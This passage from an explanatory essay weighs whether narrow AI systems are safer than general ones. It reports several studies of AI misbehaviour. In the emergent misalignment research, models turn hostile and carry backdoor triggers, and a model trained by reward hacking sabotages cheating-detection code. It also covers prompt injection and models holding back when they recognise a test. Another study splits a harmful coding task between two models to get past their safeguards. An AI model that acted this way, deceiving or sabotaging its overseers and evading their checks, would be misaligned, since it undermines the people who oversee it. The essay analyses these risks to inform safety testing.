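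A likely explanation is that the model still had the knowledge. Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's existing abilities and seldom changes the abilities themselves. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on some of them, and asked about the others. If the facts had been removed, relearning some would not bring back the rest, but the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts it wasn't retrained on.

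Circuit breaking works well with filtering because it hinders a model from using supplied text, which filtering does not. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with both was the hardest to attack overall, although fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage still defeated it. They also tried training models on false information about the subject. This failed, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them to recognise plausible answers.

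### Fine-tuning a general model for one job

Many products that companies sell as specialised are general models fine-tuned for one job. If fine-tuning mostly adds a thin layer over the model's original abilities, nearly all of them remain. The extra training can also weaken the model's safeguards, which may make it less safe than before.

Fine-tuning a model for one job can also change how it behaves in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed this with GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. The researchers fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The examples contained no opinions or life advice. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

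On eight questions that the researchers had selected, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving a bored user dangerous suggestions. The original GPT-4o never did this. On a broader set of questions, which the researchers had fixed before testing, the rate was about 6%. People usually repeat the 20% figure, which partly reflects the choice of questions.

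The strange answers did not appear when the researchers fine-tuned the model on secure code. They also did not appear when the training examples had the same insecure code but the user said it was for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone wasn't the cause. The model seems to have learned something like "I am an assistant that harms its users", which applies to much more than programming.

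In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. Anyone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have found it safe.

Later experiments found the effect with other kinds of training. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic got a similar result without training on deliberately harmful examples. Their model learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning,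 and when they asked it to help write a program that detects such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The remedies are fairly encouraging. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's normal behaviour. In the Anthropic experiment, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely stopped the problem from spreading, much as mentioning a computer-security class had. Fine-tuning on good data for an honest purpose doesn't usually cause the problem.

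Still, these experiments count against treating a fine-tuned model as a narrow one. The hurricane model, if trained on corrupted records, will forecast hurricanes badly and do nothing else wrong, but a general model fine-tuned on corrupted medical records may give bad medical advice and also start to deceive people about money. A hospital that tested it only on medicine would miss the deception. If a supplier fine-tuned ten specialist assistants on data of uneven quality, any of them could have a fault of this kind.

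### Instructions and permissions

The shallowest way to limit a model is for a company to put instructions before each conversation, such as "answer only questions about our products", without changing the model itself. The model usually follows them, but people regularly find wordings that get around them. Text that the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, can also contain instructions that it mistakes for the company's.

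Permissions are firmer because an ordinary program outside the model enforces them. If a model has no access to a bank account, no prompt will get it to move money. This holds even if the model has wrong aims or somebody has retrained it. In this one respect, permissions are better than circuit breaking, which fails after a little fine-tuning.

Permissions restrict only one installation of the model and don't change the model itself. An administrator can add a new tool in a minute, often for a good reason, and a thief who copies the model gets it without the permissions. Permissions also can't prevent harm that needs only words. A model with no tools can still explain something dangerous or talk a person into doing something foolish.

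### A medical superintelligence built on general models

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing difficult illnesses, shows how these distinctions can blur in practice. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made it the leading example of "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) used the term for very capable systems that tend to specialise in one domain, have real restrictions on their autonomy and stay under human control. He had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people would contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are, but he argued that a series of "domain specific superintelligences" poses "less severe alignment or containment challenges". As evidence of what such systems can do, he reported that MAI-DxO solved 85% of the published diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors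 solved about 20%.

MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs other AI models. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, it turns any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians. The panel can ask a question, request a test or give a diagnosis, and it checks the cost and its own reasoning before going ahead. Microsoft AI tried the orchestrator with general-purpose models from the GPT, Llama, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. The 85% figure comes from the technical paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI's o3 played every doctor on the panel.

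The system has since moved to newer general models, and Microsoft published further results in *Science* in October 2026. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the best scores came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also gives scores on the difficult cases for general models that worked alone with only a short prompt.

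| General model | Alone | Directed by MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |

The orchestrator raised GPT-5.5's score by about 15 percentage points and cut the estimated cost of each case with GPT-5 by about $3,000, from around $8,400. But most of the skill comes from the general model, and as Сизов notes, the gap between weak and strong models is larger than anything the orchestrator adds. The orchestrator made little difference on more typical cases from emergency departments, where GPT-5.5 got about 85% right with or without it.

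MAI-DxO is a general model restricted only by instructions and permissions, the shallowest kind of limit. The underlying model, GPT-5.5, keeps all its other abilities, such as writing software or drafting a persuasive letter. Suleyman may be right that a superintelligence confined to medicine would be easier to contain, but MAI-DxO is not evidence for this, because its underlying model is not confined to medicine.

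A panel that can only ask questions, order tests and diagnose has far fewer ways to do harm than an agent with a web browser and a bank account, and a doctor can read the diagnosis before acting on it. This safety advantage comes from the panel's limited autonomy, as with Karnofsky's tool, not from its narrowness. Another of Suleyman's examples of humanist superintelligence, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and feel supported, is hardly specialised.

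The comparison with doctors also needs care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians in the newer study scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and online sources, which doctors normally use. They also worked alone, whereas hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams. The AI's 83% is still much higher, but the cases were simulations, so the results can't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans to study this at a Boston hospital.

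Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a frontier model "designed specifically for healthcare", which the company is developing with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Suleyman expects to release it in 2027. Whether it will be narrow depends on how Microsoft trains it. If the company fine-tunes a general model on clinical records, the model will keep its general abilities. If it trains a new model mainly on medical data, the model may lack many of those abilities, though it will still need enough ordinary language to understand patients.

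Even a model that knew only medicine would have one of the dangerous abilities people most want to remove, because doctors need to know how infections spread and what makes some strains worse than others. When O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their filter had spared harmless biology, they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. A filter strict enough to remove the dangerous ability from a medical model might also make the model worse at medicine.

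### How to test whether a system is narrow

The experiments above suggest a way to check whether a system is narrow. Testers first write down what the system is supposed to do and which abilities it must not have. They then look for those abilities in the system as it stands, after some fine-tuning, and with tools attached. They need access to the underlying model, because testing MAI-DxO through its medical screen, for example, would mostly measure the screen. This procedure is better than having a buyer or regulator read the product description or try the product on its intended job, which a narrow system and a general one presented as narrow may do equally well.

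The testers give the system a wide range of tasks outside its domain that it shouldn't be able to do, such as programming, persuasion, planning and the dangerous parts of science. On multiple-choice questions, a system that lacks the ability should score about as well as guessing. With 1,000 questions and four options each, guessing gives 25%, and chance will rarely move the score by more than about 3 points either way. The testers should first remove questions that a model can answer from the options alone, because these would make the system appear to have abilities it lacks.

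Testers should also examine the model's behaviour, because of emergent misalignment. Rare faults take many attempts to find. If a model gives a misaligned answer 1% of the time, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 attempts and 5% for 300. No number of attempts will find a fault that depends on an unknown trigger phrase, so testers also need to know what data the model learned from.

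A low score on forbidden tasks may only mean that the ability is hidden, or that the model is holding back because it has recognised a test. Modest fine-tuning helps to reveal both. Testers should fine-tune one copy of the model on harmless text, as an ordinary customer might, and another on the forbidden subject, then test both copies again. They can also use Deeb and Roger's method, which is to teach the model half of the forbidden facts and ask about the other half.

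Any system will learn something if people train it for long enough, so the useful question is how much of a head start it has. One way to express this is a ratio:

relearning ratio = training needed by the tested system ÷ training needed by a similar system that never had the ability.

A ratio near 1 means the ability is absent. If the tested system reaches a given score after 200 training steps and the comparison system needs 20,000, the ratio is 0.01, and the tested system already had the ability. The ratio also depends on which comparison system the testers choose. A filtered general model might have a ratio near 1 when they compare it with another filtered general model, because both lack knowledge of the subject. But it isn't narrow, since it can already read and would learn the subject far faster than an untrained network would.

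How much fine-tuning a test should allow depends on who could obtain the model. If the company keeps it on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, a test with harmless text may be enough for everyday purposes. If anyone can download it, 10,000 steps is a low standard, because that much fine-tuning costs little.

Finally, the testers give the system a search engine, relevant documents and a way to run programs, and repeat the forbidden tasks. A search engine is useful to anyone, so they should compare the result with what an untrained person can do with the same tools but without the system. If the person does just as well, the system adds little. The testers should also combine the tools with the fine-tuning, because that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

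A system should count as narrow only if it does no better than guessing outside its domain, has little head start when people try to teach it something else, and gets no forbidden ability from tools that a person wouldn't also get from them. The table shows the expected results for three of the systems discussed here.

| Test | Hurricane model | General model with one subject filtered out | MAI-DxO running on GPT-5.5 |
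|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tasks | Can't attempt them | Does most of them, but not the filtered subject | The underlying model does them well |
| After fine-tuning | Almost no head start on unrelated tasks | Slow to regain the subject, quick at other things | No fine-tuning needed |
| With tools | Can't use them | Can read about the missing subject | Uses them well |
| Narrow? | Yes | No, but safer in one respect | No |

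Most products that companies call specialised would probably fail these strict standards. Such a product may still be safe enough for its job if its permissions are tight and its owner monitors it closely, but the owner should describe it as a restricted general system and not assume that it lacks any particular capability.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. MAI-DxO works with any language model, so Microsoft could replace GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 while the medical product looked much the same to a doctor. Its underlying abilities would have changed, so the testers would have to start again.

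## The harm one narrow system can do

A system can pass every test of narrowness and still be dangerous, because those tests check only whether it can do other things. A single function can lead to great harm in three ways. It may be dangerous in itself, like choosing targets for a weapon. It may be useful until somebody misuses it, like designing drugs. Or it may be normally harmless but run in so many copies that one fault affects them all at once, like steering a fleet of driverless cars.

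### Dangerous functions

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sorted several dozen possible disasters by how capable the AI is and whose decisions or mistakes cause the disaster. They counted only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, so they left out accidents with self-driving cars. Their lowest level of capability is narrow AI, which they divided into the systems of about 2018 and "robotic brains", somewhat later systems that understand some language and can run a car, a drone or a household robot.

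| Source of the disaster | Systems of about 2018 | Robotic brains |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Accident in critical infrastructure | Wrong command to a robot army |
| Human malice | AI used in dangerous biotechnology | Swarms of killer drones |
| People who accept a risk for gain | One side gains decisive power | Early use of untested systems |
| Faults in the AI | None listed | Ransomware that improves itself |
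| Many actors together | Mass unemployment | An economy that grows without people |
| A tool with no aims of its own | Progress on other weapons of mass destruction | An extremely addictive drug |

The classification also has a column for AI that pursues aims its makers didn't intend, but the column has no entries for AI below roughly human ability. Turchin and Denkenberger explain that narrow systems depend mainly on people, so methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help with them. Making systems narrow may therefore remove the danger of an AI that turns against its makers, but it doesn't protect against careless or malicious makers and users. That protection has to come from rules about who may have a system and what they may connect it to.

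Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a dangerous function. A government that believes missiles are on their way has only minutes to respond, so nuclear states have made most of the decisions in advance and automated much of the process. Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer mistakes have been one of the main causes of near misses, and that people prevented war by stepping in quickly, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. A program as narrow as AlphaZero could be among the most dangerous machines in the world if its output went to a missile command. A warning program only needs to tell missiles from everything else, but if it gets this wrong and nobody overrules it, the result could be a nuclear war.

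Turchin and Denkenberger did not think every weapon on their list could end civilisation. They thought small killer drones were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves and more likely to destabilise relations between states. They also judged that a malicious program able to attack only one kind of target would not cause human extinction. Extinction would take many such programs at once, or one that could reach almost all computers, including those in hijacked devices.

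The classification lists disasters that could happen but leaves their probabilities to future work. It is also dated, because it predicted that narrow programs would become superhuman at finding security holes while general ability lagged behind. General models now find such holes, and have found them in the Linux kernel.

### Useful functions turned to bad purposes

In 2022 a team that included Sean Ekins, the head of a drug-discovery company, and Filippa Lentzos, a lecturer in science and international security, tested how easily somebody could misuse a model that designs drugs. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules (team's article, quoted in Suuberg, 2022, *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*). These included known chemical weapons and new structures that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The model was a narrow system,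 normally used to help find medicines.

Accounts of the test often make it sound worse than it was. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, write that the model could design thousands of new weapons at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX. But the toxicity was only a prediction. As the 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The test showed how easily people can redirect such a model, but not that the molecules would work. Governments have also had effective nerve agents for decades, and someone who wanted to use one would gain little from 40,000 more candidates.

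Biology is more worrying because a virus, unlike a chemical, can spread from one person to the next. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used models from the Evo family to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made roughly 300 in the laboratory, and 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people and may help treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but the result is stronger than the one from 2022 because the researchers built what the models had designed.

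One of the main safeguards is the software that companies making DNA to order use to screen for dangerous requests. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) found that this software could not reliably recognise dangerous proteins after AI models had redesigned them. The team then helped distribute an update that caught most of the redesigned versions likely to work. Developers can also leave dangerous viruses out of a model's training data, as the makers of Evo 2 did, but Black and colleagues showed that others can partly undo this by fine-tuning.

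A design is only one step towards a weapon. Somebody also has to get the materials, make the agent and release it. Suppose a beginner has one chance in ten of managing each of these four steps. The chance of managing all four is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. A perfect design tool makes the first step certain and raises the total to 0.1%. A general assistant that gave partial help with every step, raising each to one chance in two, would raise the total to 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

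By contrast, for a government laboratory that already has a 90% chance of success at each of the other three steps, the perfect design tool raises the overall chance from about 7% to 73%. These figures are invented, and real steps aren't independent, since someone who is good at one is often good at the next. Still, the example suggests that a narrow design tool is most dangerous with the few groups that already have the other skills, while a general assistant could make many more people dangerous.

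### One fault in every copy

Waymo's driverless cars are the best case for studying a harmless function on a large scale, and they provide some of the strongest evidence that people can measure a narrow system's safety. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
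|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag inflated | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that second adjustment, the cars still had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

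Outsiders have reached a result similar to Waymo's own, which is useful because a company's account of its own safety deserves some suspicion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied Waymo's cars in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, though the sample was small.

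Nobody can produce a table like this for a general assistant. A driving system's crashes can be counted per mile and compared with those of millions of human drivers. A general assistant might write a contract and then advise on a rash, and there is no common unit for counting its mistakes across such different tasks.

Even this measurement has an important gap, because Waymo's figures for human drivers cover ordinary streets but not freeways, where its cars had problems in 2026.

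- **May.** Cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May, and Waymo took corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.
- **June.** Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. That is the count of the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), and slightly more than Slashdot reported.
- **1 October to 6 November.** Cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the problem.
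- **9 November.** Three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones, as Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from the recall notice.
- **11 November.** California barred the cars from its freeways. Another car had recently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.
- **17 November.** News came that Waymo had stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five metropolitan areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.
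- **19 November.** Waymo filed two recalls. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

One of the November recalls concerns closed lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns junctions where a police officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then something briefly blocked its view of that officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the software update for that problem before filing the recall.

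If Waymo's software misreads a row of cones, every car running it may have the same weakness, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to repeat it. Yet the weakness caused only 11 incidents between the start of October and 9 November, and Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The whole fleet had the fault, but only the few cars that came across a closed lane triggered it. A shared fault causes a mass accident only if something triggers it in many copies at once, as a bad update, a particular date or an attack might. The common-cause calculation for separate systems also applies to copies of one system.

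A failed repair also affects the whole fleet. The three cars that entered closed lanes on 9 November did so three days after the update. NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of those violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

The 271 million miles are also weaker evidence against fleet-wide failure than against ordinary crashes. For ordinary crashes, each mile is roughly an independent trial. If some kind of crash had never happened in that distance, one could be 95% confident that it happens less than once in about 90 million miles. But a bad update reaches all the cars together, so the number of trials is closer to the number of updates than to the number of miles. A company could therefore have an excellent record per mile and still know little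 about its chance of a fleet-wide failure.

The size of that disaster would depend on how many copies were in use. If a fault made one car in a hundred crash on the same morning, Waymo's present fleet would have about 45 crashes. If the same software drove 100 million cars, there would be a million crashes, far more than ambulances and hospitals could handle. That would be a national catastrophe, though not a threat to humanity's survival. It would be fairly easy to prevent by releasing updates to a few cars at a time and having several companies' software on the road.

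### Decisive power for one state

A narrow system that works perfectly could also do harm by giving its owner too much power. Turchin argues in *Narrow AI Nanny* that narrow AI could give a state a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to take over the world. The historical model is the machine that Alan Turing designed in the Second World War to help break Germany's Enigma cipher. It did only one job, but it gave the Allies a great information advantage that Germany didn't know they had.

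Turchin expects a modern version to come from the intelligence service of a nuclear power, most likely the United States or China. Such an agency already has money, secret data and mathematicians, and the state behind it has nuclear weapons, so even a modest improvement in AI could have large effects. Its programs might search surveillance data, break codes or plan strategy the way AlphaZero plans a game. Knowing an enemy's secrets would matter most, because a state can't safely act on an advantage unless it knows what its rivals have.

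Under the paper's proposal, that state would use its power to set up a worldwide "AI police" to watch for anyone building a superintelligence. So Turchin presents narrow AI both as a route to world domination and as a way to prevent something worse. Turchin describes the plan as what a purely "rational" agent would do, but doesn't recommend it. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. If the plan succeeded, it could produce a corrupt, permanent dictatorship, and the winner would more likely be pursuing nationalist aims than AI safety.

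Several of Turchin's own qualifications weaken the claim that a *narrow* system could do this. The advantage would probably require a combination of several systems and would last no more than about a year. Treating world politics as a board game would require an accurate model of the world, which Turchin thinks is unlikely without general AI. The argument also assumes that general AI lags behind narrow AI. That was reasonable in 2018, but general models have since advanced so fast that a state seeking such an advantage would probably start with one.

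The argument about domestic danger is more convincing. A government can use face recognition and searches of personal data against its own citizens without a lead over foreign rivals, and it needs only a few narrow systems to do so. Narrowness may even make the danger worse, because a general model, like a human police officer, can sometimes recognise a request as abusive and refuse it. A program that only matches faces cannot do this, so it can be used to find dissidents as easily as murderers.

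### How a general system compares

Of these harms, a mistaken nuclear launch and an engineered pandemic are the catastrophes a single narrow system could most plausibly cause. Both require something outside the system, missiles or a laboratory, so people can reduce the risk by guarding those. Fleet failures are much more likely but do less damage, and permanent domination by one state would probably require many systems under one command.

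A general system would make most of these harms worse. It could help a would-be attacker with every step towards a weapon, as in the calculation above. It could also do for a state what Turchin's collection of programs would do, without anyone having to combine separate programs. Its faults could spread further than Waymo's, which affected only driving. A flaw in a general model could appear in every hospital, bank and software company that uses it.

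A broader system might handle cones and hand signals better than one that knows only driving. Nuclear warning is harder to judge. A broader system might doubt an implausible alarm for the same kinds of reasons a person would, such as the lack of any news suggesting a war. But using one there would introduce the risk of unintended aims where they could do the most damage. Keeping the warning program narrow and leaving the decision to a person avoids that risk, provided the person has enough time and independence to say no.

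Turchin and Denkenberger raise an objection to avoiding general systems altogether. They think a superintelligence may be the best chance of controlling dangerous biotechnology, so delaying it would leave the world exposed for longer. The objection has some force, because narrow design models already exist and will keep improving. But some defences are narrow too, such as the software that screens DNA orders, which Wittmann and colleagues improved without a superintelligence.

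## What narrow systems can do together

A narrow system is safe partly because of the abilities it lacks, but another system may be able to supply them. For example, anyone who passes results from a program that only designs molecules to one that only plans chemical syntheses can both design a new drug and plan how to make it. Combining narrow systems in this way can produce general ability even if each system passes a strict test for narrowness.

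### Patchwork AGI

People usually imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one system that can do any task humans routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that has general ability although none of its members does. They compare it to a company, which can do things that no employee could do alone.

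Their example is a financial analysis report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and companies' official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D, which can write and run programs, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

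None of the four agents could have produced the report alone, but a single leading general model with the right tools probably could today. The example therefore shows how agents can divide up a job, but it doesn't show that they have to.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow for economic reasons. The most advanced general model costs more than most jobs justify, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and software that sends each job to the right one.

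That software is the orchestrator, and much of the network's ability depends on it. A better orchestrator might split tasks more sensibly or pick more suitable agents, so installing one could suddenly make the whole network more capable without changing the agents. A network might also manage without a central orchestrator if agents can find one another in a directory and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

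Agents also need a common way to communicate. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a standard way to connect AI systems to outside data and tools, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. Linking every pair among 50 agents could take 1,225 custom connections if each agent didn't support a shared standard. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents. If connecting agents takes almost no work, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

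A patchwork could include people. A network of agents might set its own objectives and hire humans only for specialised tasks or physical work, so the presence of people in a system is poor evidence that they control it. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

A single new model has a release date, and its developer can test it before then. A patchwork may have neither, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

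- The network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental tasks.
- The best groups of agents complete increasingly complex tasks, and new combinations of agents produce new abilities more often.
- Some agents settle into stable clusters that exchange a lot of data, which the researchers call "intelligence cores".

They add that the change may be gradual, in which case monitors should follow trends as well as set thresholds. Detecting any of these signs requires an observer who can see the traffic between agents and knows what each agent can do alone. A company can observe its own agents this way, but it would see only part of a network that many companies share.

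In *Nuclear-level catastrophe*, dw2 (2023) had earlier warned that improving narrow systems for jobs such as fact-checking or recognising emotions might push the whole collection over a critical threshold without anyone planning it. Tomašev and colleagues also worry more about unplanned networks than about AGI that a developer deliberately assembles from modules, because the developer could at least build in safeguards.

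The hypothesis rests partly on the weaknesses of individual models, which have shrunk. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably do software tasks that would take a skilled person three hours. METR (2026) reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. This makes it more likely that general ability will come from a single model, or from a network of models that are already quite general. But if governments or companies chose to build only narrow systems, combining them would be the main remaining route to general ability.

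### Five systems and one task

Suppose a task has five steps, and five narrow systems can each do a different one. Each system succeeds at its own step 90% of the time and can't do the other four at all. Any system working alone will complete the whole task 0% of the time. If each passes its result to the next, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five steps succeed is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

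Testers who examined the five systems separately would correctly conclude that none could do the task alone, but they would miss that the five could do it together.

| Arrangement | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| One system alone | 0% |
| Four of the five, chained | 0% |
| All five, chained | 59% |
| All five, but each of the four transfers also fails 10% of the time | 39% |
| All five, with one more try at any step that fails | 95% |

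The jump from 0% to 59% happens when the fifth system becomes available, even if that system is something as ordinary as a program for ordering supplies. But the chain fails if any one system is missing, so a government worried about a particular task could concentrate on guarding the step that is hardest to replace.

The last two rows show why protocols and checking matter. A good protocol prevents failures when systems transfer results, and the second attempt is possible only if something in the chain detects that the first one failed. Long chains depend on this even more, because without retries, a chain of 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time would finish only 12% of its tasks.

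Testing every possible chain isn't practical, because 100 systems can form about nine billion chains of five different systems. Testers would have to start with the chains that the systems' connections permit, and test again when somebody adds a connection. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict problems such as collusion, or one agent's error spreading through a group.

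*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from an experiment with two language models. Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to get the models to write code with security holes. Claude 3 Opus was capable but refused harmful requests, while a version of Llama 2 whose safeguards had been bypassed was willing but less capable. Alone, each succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave Claude 3 Opus the difficult parts that looked harmless and Llama 2 the harmful parts, the two models together succeeded 43% of the time.

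Both models were general, and they are now old. One was safe because it lacked the skill to cause harm, and the other because it refused to. Narrow systems also depend for their safety on lacking something needed to cause harm. Hammond and colleagues describe how narrow chemistry systems could become dangerous when combined. One plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third works out how to make them. Connected in a loop, they could propose, test and improve dangerous compounds, which none of them could do alone.

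### When a team does better than its best member

The five-step example assumes that the systems work together smoothly. According to research reviewed in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), whether real AI teams do so depends heavily on the task, and adding agents doesn't guarantee better results.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most careful tests, using teams of four language models with different strengths. The models discussed each problem for four rounds, without assigned roles, and then voted. On 100 questions from each of five difficult sets, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. This is a demanding standard, because the researchers counted whichever model did best on a given question as the best member for that question.

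The teams fell short even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did worse. Human teams usually match their best member once they know who it is. But because the models compromised, performance hardly suffered when the researchers instructed one member to sabotage the team.

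A trained orchestrator can do better than free discussion among models. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) reports results for an orchestrator that directed three small models with about eight billion parameters each. The table gives percentage scores on three standard tests.

| | General knowledge | School mathematics | Programming |
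|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 78.2 | 90.0 | 72.4 |
| Team after one round of training | 61.1 | 69.1 | 67.0 |
| Team after five rounds of training | 82.7 | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The team did worse than its best member on all three tests at first but better by the end, with the biggest gain in programming. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation a team uses. Still, the results support Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion that a better orchestrator can raise a network's ability.

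*SciOrch* (2026) suggests how orchestrators achieve this. Its trained orchestrator divided science questions among several general models. In six of nine subjects, it relied most on the model that did best in that subject on its own. In the other three, it relied most on a different model, because a model that isn't the best at a whole question may still be the best at one part of it, such as reading a graph.

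Without such training, orchestrators often choose badly. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), researchers told a small model to get the best results at the lowest cost on 300 very hard questions. It sent 73% of them to GPT-5, the strongest model available, with little regard for cost. Choosing which models to include is also difficult. *OrchSLM* (2026) points out that adding a model makes it more likely that at least one has the right answer but can also make that answer harder to pick out. If one model out of four is right and the other three make the same mistake, a majority vote will reject the right answer.

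All of these teams consisted of general models, so they are only indirect evidence about narrow ones. The orchestrator experiments are probably more relevant, because a hurricane model can't join a discussion or change its vote. Some other program has to decide when to use its forecast and what to do with it. For unfamiliar tasks, that program may need broad knowledge, as Richard Ngo argued about Drexler's services. A patchwork of narrow systems might therefore have a general model coordinating it, and that model would be the most important part to restrict.

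Very large groups of agents can already work on one problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find the proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. This result would support the patchwork hypothesis only if the agents were specialists with different abilities, because a group of copies of one general model has general ability from the start.

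### How groups fail

A group can also cause harm that none of its members would cause alone, even if it is less capable than its best member. Hammond and colleagues sort such failures into three types:

- **Miscoordination:** agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together.
- **Conflict:** agents have different goals and end up with a result that is worse for them than another they could have reached.
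- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check one another.

They also describe seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Three concern the agents, which may have private information, be unable to make trustworthy promises, or have learned bad behaviour because competition rewarded it. Three concern the network, where small changes can have large effects, agents can react to one another in runaway loops, and attackers have more ways in. The last is that the group may develop abilities or goals that no member has.

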